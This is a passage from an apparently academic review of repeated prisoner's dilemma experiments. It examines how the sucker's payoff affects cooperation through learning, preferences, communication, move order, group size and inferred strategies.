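A player who cooperates alone is only slightly less likely to try cooperating again at S = 70, but two-thirds less likely at S = 0. Weighting the four outcomes by how often they occur gives an average cooperation rate of 46 percent at S = 70, the same as before, and 33 percent at S = 0. The actual rates in Potsdam's second supergame were 43 and 21 percent, so the model predicts the pattern correctly but understates how fast cooperation declines.

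In the model, learning accounts for about 88 percent of the variation between treatments in first-round cooperation by the last supergame, and the direct effect of the payoffs accounts for the rest. Most of the influence of S would then come from the experience of earning it. This would explain why S has little effect in an experiment with one supergame, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that subjects in Potsdam expected less cooperation at S = 0 before they had any experience.

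The model also predicts that g and ℓ have separate effects even when their sum is the same. A game with a larger loss and a smaller gain should have more cooperation where cooperation is well above the risk-dominance threshold, and less near or below the threshold. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say there are too few experiments to test this directly. The 2011 experiment by Blonski and colleagues provides tentative evidence for it. Among games with the same g + ℓ, those with the larger loss had less cooperation below the threshold and, in one pair above it, more.

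A model in which players learn from past payoffs reduced the error in predicting average cooperation by 73 percent relative to a constant guess. A model in which players update their beliefs about partners and then choose between tit-for-tat and Always Defect reduced it by 63 percent. However, the two models also differ in how players behave after the first round. When players choose among fixed strategies according to past payoffs, the reduction is 66 percent, so the way people learn accounts for little of the difference. We cannot tell from these data whether people avoid cooperation because they expect to be exploited or because cooperating has lowered their payoffs before.

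### When the partner is certain to play Grim

Pairing people with a computer whose strategy they know removes the fear of defection. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, 100 university students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames against a computer that used Grim. The instructions explained the strategy, a quiz checked that subjects understood it, and the screen showed the computer's next move before each choice. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so g was 1 and ℓ was 0.33. To maximise expected points, a player should always cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below.

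The students' first-round cooperation with the robot rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. For pairs of people with the same payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that cooperation rises over the same range of δ from 46 to 56 percent in the first supergame, and from 16 to 63 percent after 25 supergames. At δ = 0.7, students therefore cooperated about 13 percentage points more with the robot than experienced people would with each other. This difference is a rough measure of how much uncertainty about the partner reduces cooperation when the loss is small. It should be much greater with a loss as large as in Andres's game at S = 0.

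Even so, about a quarter of the students' first choices at δ = 0.7 were defections, although they had nothing to fear from the computer. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the subjects' first choices were cooperative, although defection paid better. Only 2 percent of the students and 1 percent of the online workers made the best choice every time. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting. Because the computer always kept defecting once a subject had defected, this could only earn them S instead of P. Some of what looks like fear in ordinary experiments may therefore be confusion or inattention.

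Subjects also often began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, and they did this more as they gained experience. They had no basis for the guess, because the chance of another round never changed. When two people play each other, though, such guesses would make S matter after the first round too, because a player with a low S has a reason to stop cooperating before the partner does.

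The experiment kept S at 15 throughout, so it shows how people behave without uncertainty but not whether S still affects them. Lowering S in the same design would test this cleanly. The computer never defects first, so fear of defection could not explain a drop in first-round cooperation. A drop would mean subjects had misunderstood the computer or that the low number in the payoff table had put them off.

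### A taste for cooperation

Some people may enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake. Kartal and Müller (*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, 2018) assume that players differ in this taste and cannot observe each other's. Each player chooses between Always Defect and a cooperative strategy such as Grim. In equilibrium, players whose taste for cooperation is above some cutoff choose the cooperative strategy, and the rest choose Always Defect.

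In this model, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner, p, is the share of players above the cutoff, whereas the usual calculation takes p as given. When S falls, players at the cutoff no longer find cooperation worth the risk and switch to defection. This lowers p and makes cooperation riskier for everyone else, so the cutoff rises further. Kartal and Müller prove that a lower S strictly reduces cooperation in the most cooperative equilibrium.

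To see how strong the taste would have to be in Potsdam, suppose that a player values each round of mutual cooperation at γ points more than the 90 it pays. With an expected four rounds, cooperation is worthwhile if

p × (20 + 4γ) ≥ (1 − p) × (80 − S).

If players knew the average first-round cooperation rates (51 percent at S = 70 and 22 percent at S = 0), someone at the cutoff at S = 70 would have a γ of about −3, so no special taste for mutual cooperation is necessary. At S = 0, γ would have to be about 66, which means that a fifth of the subjects valued mutual cooperation at nearly twice its payoff, and that seems too high. But subjects disagreed about how likely their partner was to cooperate, and someone who put the chance at 60 percent would need a γ of only 8 at S = 0. A modest taste for mutual cooperation combined with optimism explains cooperation at S = 0 more plausibly than either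 alone.

A taste for cooperation is most useful for explaining why some people cooperate even where standard theory rules it out. It also implies that S can matter below the equilibrium threshold, where it should not affect players who care only about points. In Kartal and Müller's model, some players would still like to cooperate there if they could trust their partner, and a lower S makes fewer of them take the risk. Their experiments do not test this, because they vary the order of moves and the chance to communicate but not S.

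### Altruism and inequity aversion

Generosity towards the partner seems to explain little of the cooperation in repeated games. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) studied 278 people who had played repeated games with δ = 0.875 and then decided how much of $6 to give to a stranger. The games used four payoff tables, and a random error reversed one choice in eight. People who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more in the repeated game, but only under the one table for which cooperation was not an equilibrium. When asked about their motives, a large majority rated long-term earnings as more important than helping the partner or doing the right thing.

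The study is stronger evidence against pure altruism than against a taste for cooperation. Someone who gives nothing to a stranger may still enjoy cooperating with a partner who cooperates too. The gain and the loss were also equal in every payoff table, so the study cannot show whether generous people respond differently to S.

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs. In the usual model, a person loses α points of satisfaction for every point by which the partner is ahead and β for every point by which the partner is behind. Dreber and colleagues tried α = 2 and β = 0.6, values that earlier research had suggested. With these values, inequity aversion did not help explain which strategies people used.

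Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 12 experiments. They wanted to explain why cooperative subjects almost always keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, even in games where defecting would earn them more. They propose that these subjects consider only the present round, expect the partner to be like themselves and dislike inequality. For such a person, a single round can be a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does. After mutual cooperation both players expect cooperation, after mutual defection both expect defection, and after a mismatch they randomise between the two.

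Backhaus and Breitmoser scored versions of the model on a scale from 0 for random choice to 100 for a perfect account of the cooperative subjects' strategies. The version with self-interest and accurate beliefs about the partner scored 23. Adding inequity aversion raised the score to 63, then adding the assumption that people expect partners like themselves raised it to 74, and adding limited foresight raised it to 93. Inequity aversion produced the largest increase, although the increases could differ if the assumptions were added in another order. Backhaus and Breitmoser attribute the contrast with Dreber and colleagues partly to limited foresight, which the earlier study did not consider, and partly to their own freedom to estimate α and β.

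As an explanation for the effect of S, however, this combination has a problem. Take a person with α = 2 and β = 0.6 who considers only one round of Andres's game:

| | Partner cooperates, S = 70 | Partner defects, S = 70 | Partner cooperates, S = 0 | Partner defects, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 90 | 70 − 2 × 30 = 10 | 90 | 0 − 2 × 100 = −200 |
| **Player defects** | 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 82 | 80 | 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 | 80 |

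At S = 70, this person gains 8 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 70 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation requires a belief of at least 0.90 that the other player will cooperate. At S = 0, the gain is 50 and the loss is 280, so the required belief is 0.85. Cooperation is therefore slightly easier to justify at the lower sucker's payoff, the opposite of what happened in Potsdam, because the lower payoff increases the discomfort of exploiting someone else as well as the discomfort of being exploited.

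The problem does not depend on these values. In Andres's game, lowering S from 70 to 0 never raises the required belief if β is below 1 and people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. Backhaus and Breitmoser do not impose those restrictions, so the calculation does not refute their model. But they relate the number of people who start by cooperating to the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, which already depends on S. Inequity aversion may help explain how cooperators behave later in a supergame, but the effect of S on whether people start by cooperating still needs another explanation.

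### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and S is the worst payoff in the game. Risk aversion should hardly matter if people think in terms of lifetime earnings, because cooperating with a defector costs at most 44 cents in Andres's experiment. It could matter more if they judge each round separately. For example, if they value a round at the square root of its points, the break-even belief rises from 0.80 to 0.89 at S = 0, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 at S = 70. Risk aversion could therefore increase the effect of a very low sucker's payoff.

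Risk aversion can't fully replace the fear of defection as an explanation, because a player who is certain that the partner plays Grim never risks earning S. There is also little evidence that risk aversion matters here. Dreber and colleagues found no consistent relation between subjects' risk attitudes and their cooperation. Against the robots, risk aversion should have caused too much defection, but the more common error in the first round was too much cooperation. To justify defecting at δ = 0.67, a subject would also have had to be much more risk-averse than the usual estimates (above 1.1 on a scale where a Danish study found an average of 0.74).

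### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The next table compares what three of the explanations predict for experiments that nobody appears to have run.

| Experiment | Fear of defection, players who care only about points | Learning from one's own payoffs | Private taste for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower S in a game where mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | No effect | Small effect at first, larger with experience | Less cooperation from the start |
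| Lower S in a single supergame with many subjects | Large effect if people foresee their partners' fear | Small effect | Large effect if people foresee their partners' fear |
| Show subjects the results of other pairs before they play | Cooperation changes as beliefs change | No effect | Cooperation changes as beliefs change |

The single-supergame experiment would be the easiest. For Andres's payoffs, the learning model predicts a first-round difference of 7 percentage points. The difference in his first supergame was 18 points, with a standard error of about 12, so it is compatible with both the prediction and the 29-point average over all five supergames. With 160 subjects per treatment, the standard error would fall to between 5 and 6 points. Each subject would be an independent observation, because nobody would have met a partner before choosing.

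Showing subjects other people's results would separate the effect of beliefs from that of personal experience. A subject who sees cooperators earn nothing learns as much about potential partners as one who cooperates and earns nothing, but doesn't suffer the loss. If only subjects who suffer the loss stop cooperating, a low S discourages cooperation mainly through their own losses rather than their beliefs about partners.

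In the newer Potsdam experiment, Andres and colleagues tell subjects their chance of meeting a Grim player, which could make it possible to distinguish tastes from beliefs. If people care only about expected points, everyone given the same chance and the same S should start cooperating at the same discount factor. If tastes differ, the switching points should vary, and some people should choose Grim even where it lowers their expected points. Comparing the switching points with each subject's attitude to risk would then show whether the most risk-averse people respond most to S.

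## Communication, order of moves and group size

If people respond to the sucker's payoff because they fear earning it, they should respond less when their partner seems more likely to cooperate. Experimenters have changed that likelihood by letting players talk before the game, letting one player see the other's move before choosing, and adding players. Some of these experiments didn't also vary the sucker's payoff, so they provide only indirect evidence about its effect.

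### Talking before the game

Of the 132 students in the Potsdam experiment, 60 could chat with their partner for 60 seconds before each supergame. They could write anything that did not reveal who they were, but nothing bound them to what they agreed. Half of them played with S = 70 and half with S = 0. Andres reports these first-round cooperation rates, with p-values from one-sided rank tests:

| Supergame | S = 70, with chat | S = 0, with chat | p |
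|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 0.409 |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 0.090 |
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 0.012 |
| 4 | 93% | 77% | 0.144 |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 0.035 |
| All five | 97% | 78% | 0.055 |

Without chat, students cooperated 51 percent of the time on average at S = 70 and 22 percent at S = 0. A minute of chat raised these averages by 46 and 56 points. Chat therefore raised cooperation more than increasing the sucker's payoff from 0 to 70, which added 29 points when students could not talk.

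The gap in cooperation between the two values of S was 19 points with chat and 29 without. The experiment is too small to show that talking makes people less sensitive to S. The variation between matching groups implies a standard error of about 15 points for the 10-point difference between the two gaps. The 19-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. Cooperation at S = 70 was also so close to 100 percent that it had little room to rise and widen the gap.

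The effect of S appeared only with experience. In the first supergame, 27 of 30 students cooperated at S = 70 and 26 of 30 at S = 0. In the last, all 30 cooperated at S = 70 and 21 of 30 at S = 0. One possible reason is that when S is low, cooperation is worthwhile only if the group has few defectors. If one member of a matching group of six always defects, four of a cooperator's five partners cooperate, which is exactly the 80 percent needed to make cooperation worthwhile at S = 0. With a second defector, cooperation is no longer worthwhile on average, unless the chat reveals whom to avoid. At S = 70, it is still worthwhile with three defectors in the group.

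If this is what happened, some groups at S = 0 should have stayed cooperative while others collapsed. The standard deviation of cooperation across the five groups did rise, from 14 points in the first supergame to 34 in the last. This is only weak support, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 19 points if students chose independently, and more if partners who had just talked tended to make the same choice.

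Students who could chat also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the first supergame, the average estimate was 82 percent at S = 70 and 85 percent at S = 0. Without chat, estimates had been about 20 points lower at S = 0 than at S = 70, so talking removed the initial difference in expectations. By the last supergame, the average was still 82 percent at S = 70 but had fallen to 69 percent at S = 0.

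### Why some doubt is enough for S to matter

A promise to cooperate is weak evidence that a player will cooperate in this game. A player who plans to defect earns an expected 340 points from a partner who plays Grim and 320 from one who always defects. Sincere and insincere players therefore both want their partner to trust them, which gives both a reason to promise cooperation. A player who trusts a false promise loses 80 − S points.

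Even a small doubt keeps this loss relevant. For someone who is 90 percent sure that the partner will play Grim, cooperating has an expected advantage over defecting of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × (80 − S),

which is 17 points at S = 70 and 10 points at S = 0. For someone who is completely sure, the advantage is 20 points at both values. Talking can therefore make S irrelevant only if it removes all doubt.

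Andres builds his theory of communication on this point. He assumes that talking raises a player's belief above one half but not to 1, so the threshold for δ lies between the risk-dominance and equilibrium thresholds and still depends on S.

Andres does not specify the exact belief in the 2023 version of the paper. In the 2024 version, he proposes 0.9, which gives thresholds of 0.53 at S = 70 and 0.65 at S = 0. He also proves that the threshold rises as S falls for any belief strictly between 0 and 1. The 2024 version adds estimates of the strategies that students used. He estimates that, with chat, nobody played Always Defect at S = 70, but 13 percent did at S = 0.

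The results support the claim that some doubt remained, but not the particular figure of 0.9, because any belief between one half and 1 would predict less cooperation at S = 0. The average stated beliefs were also lower than 0.9. At S = 0, the average was 0.85 in the first supergame, which gives a threshold of 0.71, just below the actual δ of 0.75. In the last supergame the average was 0.69, which gives a threshold of 0.82. A player with that belief should have defected, yet 70 percent of the students cooperated.

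Few students may have held beliefs near the average of 69. Beliefs at S = 0 in the last supergame had a standard deviation of 38 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 46, which would require everyone to answer either 0 or 100. Many students were probably close to certain that their partner would cooperate, while a minority expected defection. Chat may have left students with very different beliefs rather than giving them all a moderate doubt.

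### What the students wrote

Andres looked for signs of doubt in the 150 chats. He used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and then groups chats with similar content. The chats appeared to fall into two groups. In one, students mostly agreed to choose A, the cooperative action, and used words such as "perfect", "super" and "clear". In the other, they discussed both A and B and often used the words "risk" and "trust".

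Two research assistants also independently sorted the chats into simple agreements and discussions of the dilemma. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and fairly well with the program (above 0.62). In late supergames, students whose chats mentioned both actions expected less cooperation from their partners and cooperated less themselves than those who simply agreed on A.

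The chats show that some students were thinking about the risk of cooperating, which fits the fear explanation. They don't show that talking about risk reduced cooperation, since students who already distrusted their partner may have been more likely to raise the subject. The program also sorted chats from both values of S together, so if students at S = 0 talked more about risk, part of the difference in cooperation would come from the payoff.

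### Seeing the partner's move first

Talking leaves some doubt about what a partner will do, because the partner can break a promise. A sequential prisoner's dilemma removes that doubt for the second mover, who sees the first mover's choice in each round before responding. The second mover can avoid ever earning S by cooperating only after the first mover has cooperated, but a first mover who cooperates still risks earning S.

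Having players move in sequence does not change the equilibrium threshold. A second mover facing a Grim player weighs the same payoffs as a player in the simultaneous game, so the condition on δ is the same. A first mover facing Grim can never earn T, because the second mover sees a defection and defects in the same round. The first mover therefore earns R in every round by cooperating or P in every round by defecting, and always prefers to cooperate. Only the second mover's condition matters, and it does not contain S.

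What changes is how much confidence each player needs. If δ is above the threshold, a second mover loses nothing by being willing to cooperate, even if the first mover always defects. A first mover who is sure that the second mover understands this can also cooperate safely. A first mover who is unsure still has to think about S. In the online appendix to *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (2022), Ghidoni and Suetens show that a first mover who cares only about expected points should cooperate if the chance of meeting a cooperative second mover is above

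(P − S) / (R − S + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)).

For Andres's payoffs, the confidence a first mover needs is 0.20 at S = 70 and 0.67 at S = 0, compared with 0.33 and 0.80 when both players move at once. First movers need less confidence, but S still has a large effect on the amount.

Ghidoni and Suetens (2019), in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, compared simultaneous and sequential moves in an experiment with 540 participants in Valencia. They used the payoffs and continuation probabilities from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, in which T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Each participant played 50 supergames within a group of ten, all with the same payoffs and either all simultaneous or all sequential. In the sequential games, a random draw before each supergame determined who moved first.

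The next table shows cooperation in the first rounds of the last 20 supergames. The last column gives the proportion, calculated from the formula above, of second movers who must be cooperative for a first mover to gain by cooperating.

| δ | R | Simultaneous | Sequential, both roles | First movers | Second movers, after cooperation | Proportion first movers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 3% | 7% | 10% | 44% | 48% |
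| 0.5 | 40 | 16% | 54% | 62% | 73% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 51% | 92% | 95% | 93% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 25% | 65% | 70% | 83% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 79% | 84% | 89% | 89% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 12% |

In three of the six games, cooperation was about 40 percentage points higher with sequential moves, although the equilibrium threshold was the same under both orders. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in these games, but many people fail to reach it when they move simultaneously. The order of moves made no significant difference in the other three games, where cooperation was already very high or could not be an equilibrium. Each simultaneous game had only three independent groups, but adding the data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment led to the same conclusions. Cooperation started at similar levels under both orders, and the difference grew with experience, as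 did the effect of the sucker's payoff in Potsdam.

Protection from the sucker's payoff cannot explain the whole increase, because moving first also removes the chance to earn T by defecting on a cooperator. With δ = 0.5 and R = 40, cooperating with a Grim player earns only 5 points more than defecting when both players move at once, but 30 points more for a first mover. Since the possible loss from cooperating with a defector is 13 points in both cases, first movers must have cooperated more because they had more to gain from it or because they trusted second movers more.

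Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, only 44 percent of second movers cooperated after the first mover did, slightly less than the 48 percent needed for first movers to benefit from cooperating. Had the sucker's payoff been 15 instead of 12, the required rate would have been only 42 percent, so cooperating would have benefited them if second movers had behaved the same way. The sucker's payoff could thus matter to first movers even below the equilibrium threshold. But the 44 percent figure comes from few observations, because first movers seldom cooperated in this game, and the calculation assumes that second movers who cooperated once would have continued.

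Some second movers defected on a cooperator even where future cooperation was worth more. They could not have feared earning S, because they had already seen the first mover cooperate. One reason may be that people differ in how much they care about their partner. Before the repeated games, participants chose between an equal division of money and one that gave them 50 points and another person 12, the same payoffs as when a player defects on a cooperator. People who chose the equal division were about 8 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a first mover had cooperated.

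In a sequential game, lowering S would make first movers more cautious but could make second movers more cooperative if they care about their partner. Suppose a second mover loses a tenth of a point of satisfaction for every point of advantage over the first mover. With Andres's payoffs, Ghidoni and Suetens's formula gives this person a threshold for δ of 0.41 at S = 70 and 0 at S = 0, because defecting hurts the first mover much more when S is low. A purely selfish second mover has a threshold of 0.5 at both values. Ghidoni and Suetens kept S at 12 throughout, so their experiment does not test the effect of lowering S.

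### Larger groups

Adding players makes it less likely that everyone cooperates. If each player independently cooperates with a probability of 0.9, a player with one partner has a 90 percent chance of meeting only cooperators. With three partners the chance is 73 percent, and with eight it is 43 percent. Depending on the game's rules, a single defector may leave a cooperator with the full sucker's payoff or with only part of that loss.

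In Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, a player's payoff is the average of what the two-player table would give against each of the others. With R = 14 and S = 6, a cooperator who has seven cooperative partners and one defector earns 13. The expected payoff from the first moment of play is therefore the same in every group size. A larger group makes cooperation riskier only because one defection is enough to set off Grim and end cooperation for everyone. If p is the probability that each of the others plays Grim in a group of N players, cooperation pays if

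p^(N−1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ p × g + (1 − p) × ℓ.

The left side is the value of future cooperation multiplied by the chance that everyone else cooperates, and it shrinks as the group grows. The right side is the expected payoff a player gives up by cooperating at the start. It depends on the sucker's payoff through ℓ but not on the number of players. When N = 2, the condition is the same as for the two-player game.

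The experiment, which took place in Düsseldorf in 2019, had groups of two, three, four, six and nine players. In every supergame, a session of 24 people split into one group of each size. All groups used one of three payoff tables, which the computer selected at random:

| Payoff table | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Defensive | 18 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
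| Offensive | 22 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The defensive table differs from the neutral one only in the sucker's payoff, and the change is much smaller than in Potsdam. Subjects played 21 supergames in continuous time, so they could change their action at any moment. A supergame lasted a minute on average, with a 599 in 600 chance of continuing after each tenth of a second. In three sessions, subjects could only cooperate or defect, while in the other three they could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation in between.

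Averaged over all two-action games, cooperation was 57 percent in groups of two and 13 percent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation. Lowering the sucker's payoff S from 6 to 2 reduced cooperation by about 9 percentage points over the whole supergame and by 11 points in initial choices. Raising the temptation payoff T instead reduced cooperation by 12 points over the whole supergame and by 18 points in initial choices. Both payoff changes have the same effect on the risk-dominance threshold, but only the change in T affects the equilibrium threshold.

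The response to S is surprising because so little money was at stake. A cooperator who meets a defector and switches to defection after two seconds loses only two seconds' worth of earnings. Because each subject earned the average of 21 supergames, lowering S from 6 to 2 increased that loss by less than one cent. Some subjects may have kept cooperating with a defector for much longer than two seconds. If not, they reacted to the low number in the payoff table more strongly than its effect on their earnings justified.

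The next table shows how the change in S affects the two theoretical measures, alongside the change in cooperation that Martínez-Martínez and Normann's regression implies for each group size.

| Players | SizeBAD, S = 6 | SizeBAD, S = 2 | Risk-dominance threshold, S = 6 | Risk-dominance threshold, S = 2 | Estimated change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −16 points |
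| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 | −14 points |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.92 | −12 points |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 | −9 points |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.996 | 0.997 | −4 points |

SizeBAD and the risk-dominance threshold usually move together, but they diverge here because δ is very high. When S changes, SizeBAD hardly changes in pairs, which suggests that S should not affect their cooperation. However, the risk-dominance threshold and estimated cooperation both change most in pairs. This favours the threshold as a predictor, although cooperation in the largest groups was so low that it had little room to fall.

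The estimates for individual group sizes are less certain than they look. The regression assumes that the effect of S changes by the same amount with each additional player. The two-action results come from only three independent sessions, with only 21 pairs playing each payoff table. Average cooperation among these pairs was higher at S = 6 than at S = 2, but the paper reports a lower median at S = 6 (78 percent, in the neutral game) than at S = 2 (93 percent, in the defensive game).

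Andres wrote that, in a 2022 version of this study, S affected cooperation only in late supergames. The 2025 version finds an average effect of S across all 21 supergames but does not estimate it separately for early and late ones, so it does not establish when the effect begins. Cooperation in groups of two and three rose with experience, by 29 and 45 points respectively between the first seven and last seven supergames, which would leave more room for S to matter later.

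With the slider, the change in S had no significant effect, and cooperation was much lower, especially in small groups. A lower S should particularly discourage players from using the slider to build trust in small steps. If both players move from defection to half cooperation, each gains 2 points in the neutral game but only 1 in the defensive game. A player who takes that step alone loses 2 points in the neutral game and 4 in the defensive game. Cooperation was probably too low in both games for a difference to show.

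### Testing what people believe about a group

The calculations for larger groups assume that players treat the others' choices as independent. Players might instead expect everyone in a group to behave alike, and then adding players would not make cooperation riskier. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these beliefs. In its main games, cooperation succeeds only if every player cooperates, so one defector harms a cooperator as much as several would.

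They varied both the number of players and the gain from defecting on cooperators. As Martínez-Martínez and Normann point out, they also set the gain equal to the loss from cooperating alone, so their payoff changes do not isolate the effect of S. When the two are equal, someone with independent beliefs should cooperate if the probability that each partner will cooperate is at least

(ℓ(1 − δ)/δ)^(1/(N−1)).

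For example, with ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, the required probability is 0.33 with one partner and 0.69 with three. An experimenter would have to cut both the gain and the loss to one-ninth to bring it back to 0.33 with three partners. If players expected all their partners to behave alike, the required probability would be 0.33 in both group sizes, and cutting the gain and loss this much would make cooperation much easier.

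Boczoń and colleagues found that adding players greatly reduced long-run cooperation when payoffs stayed the same. When they also lowered the gain and loss enough to keep the required probability constant, long-run cooperation did not change significantly. Both results fit independent beliefs, but the second is the more demanding test because two large changes had to cancel each other out.

The same calculation did not predict initial cooperation well, although in two-player games it predicts both initial and later cooperation. This may be because people start out hopeful and learn only during play how hard it is for a whole group to cooperate. If 80 percent of players cooperate at the start, a pair has a 64 percent chance of full cooperation and a group of four has only a 41 percent chance, so the same initial willingness can lead to very different results later.

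In another version, only two of the four players had to cooperate for the group to succeed. This was easier in principle, but players had to work out who would cooperate and who could benefit without doing so. Cooperation was lower than in the ordinary two-player game. When Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size halfway through a session, behaviour at first partly reflected the old size, then moved to the level normal for the new one. People seem to revise what they expect from others when group size changes.

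Boczoń and colleagues studied a game in which fewer than 1 percent of players initially cooperated without communication. Free-form chat beforehand raised initial cooperation to 95 percent and longer-run cooperation to 80 percent. They conclude that measures of risk such as SizeBAD no longer predict behaviour when players can make explicit agreements. The Potsdam results suggest a more limited conclusion, because S still seemed to affect students who could talk. But Boczoń and colleagues did not vary S separately, and the difference in Potsdam was only borderline significant, so neither experiment settles how much S affects cooperation when players can communicate.

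Chat also stopped increasing cooperation when Boczoń and colleagues changed the discount rate so that cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Players could still reassure one another, but they had almost nothing to gain from keeping their word.

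## Which strategies people use, and when a higher sucker's payoff can hurt

A higher sucker's payoff makes it less risky to start cooperating, but it can also weaken the punishment for defecting, depending on which strategies people use. Under Grim, the punishment is equally severe whatever S is. A tit-for-tat player, however, cooperates again once the defector has cooperated alone for one round, and a higher S raises the defector's payoff in that round.

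### Working out strategies from choices

Researchers can observe only part of a strategy. If two players cooperate in every round, both could be playing Grim, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, because these strategies differ only after someone defects. The most informative rounds follow a one-sided defection, in which one player earned T and the other S. Such rounds are rare when nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects.

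Dal Bó and Fréchette developed one way to infer strategies from subjects' choices. They list candidate strategies and assume that each subject follows one of them in every supergame, but makes a mistake with some fixed probability in each round. They then find the share of subjects using each strategy and the probability of a mistake that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose that mistakes happen 5 percent of the time, and that a subject's choices depart from tit-for-tat once and from Grim five times. Each extra mistake makes the choices 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less likely, so they are 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as likely under tit-for-tat as under Grim.

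The method recovers the right shares from simulated data, but only if the list includes the strategies that people use. If a popular strategy is missing, the method counts its users as using whichever listed strategy is most similar.

The alternative is to ask subjects for a complete plan. However, people may not normally think in plans, may not know how to describe what they do as a plan, and may behave differently once asked for one. To check both methods, Dal Bó and Fréchette had the same subjects make choices and specify plans. The strategies they estimated from the choices broadly agreed with the plans.

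### How strategies change with the payoffs

The next table shows the percentage of subjects using each of four strategies at δ = 0.75, as reported by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. In rows that add up to less than 100, the remaining subjects used other strategies.

| Experiment | g | ℓ | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
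|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2008, estimated | 2 | 2 | 64 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Harvard, 2008, estimated | 1 | 1 | 30 | 21 | 40 | 9 |
| New York, 2011, estimated | 2.57 | 1.86 | 66 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| New York, 2011, estimated | 0.67 | 0.87 | 11 | 4 | 21 | 8 |
| New York, 2011, estimated | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2015, plans | 2.57 | 1.86 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2015, plans | 0.09 | 0.57 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 |

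The Harvard data come from *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), a study of whether people gain from paying to punish a partner. Two control groups played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without the option to punish. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in the first group and 3 in the second. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. The share of players using Always Defect was 64 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second, and cooperation over all rounds was 21 percent in the first and 43 percent in the second.

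A higher sucker's payoff did not cause this change, because S was −2 and P was 0 in both groups. The larger benefit raised R from 1 to 2 and T from 3 to 4. This halved both the gain and the loss, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The two groups also had only 28 and 22 subjects.

In all three experiments, Always Defect became less common as the gain and the loss fell. How cooperators punish a defection, with Grim or with tit-for-tat, is much less certain. In the game with g = 0.09, the estimates give 2 percent Grim and 55 percent tit-for-tat, but the plans give 35 and 30 percent. The likely reasons are that the two experiments had different subjects and candidate strategies, and that most subjects cooperated in this game, so there were few defections that could distinguish the two strategies.

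### Strategies when only the sucker's payoff changes

The best evidence on the effect of S alone is Breitmoser's analysis of the 2011 experiment by Blonski and colleagues. He compares the two games with δ = 0.75 and g = 1, which have different losses. The table shows how often subjects cooperated, given what happened in the previous round.

| Situation | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 35% | 4% |
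| After mutual cooperation | 81% | 98% |
| After one player cooperated alone | 30% | 28% |
| After mutual defection | 5% | 0.4% |

A much lower S greatly reduced first-round cooperation but barely changed how people responded to a one-sided defection. Anyone who plays Always Defect defects in the first round, so the first row also shows that at most about 65 percent of people played it when ℓ = 1, and at most about 96 percent when ℓ = 8. The true share may be well below these limits. It was 30 percent in the second Harvard group, which had the same δ, g and ℓ as the game with ℓ = 1.

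So few people cooperated at ℓ = 8 that the figures for mutual cooperation are very weak evidence that a low S makes cooperation last longer. Fewer than three subjects in that game reached mutual cooperation at least three times, and the same is true of each kind of one-sided outcome.

Mutual defection was common in both games, so the last row is more reliable. The confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap (3 to 7 percent and 0 to 1 percent). A higher S may therefore make people more willing to try cooperating again after both have defected, as one would expect if they lose one-eighth as much by trying. Part of the difference could also be because more people at ℓ = 1 had been willing to cooperate in the first place.

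### Do people randomise after a defection?

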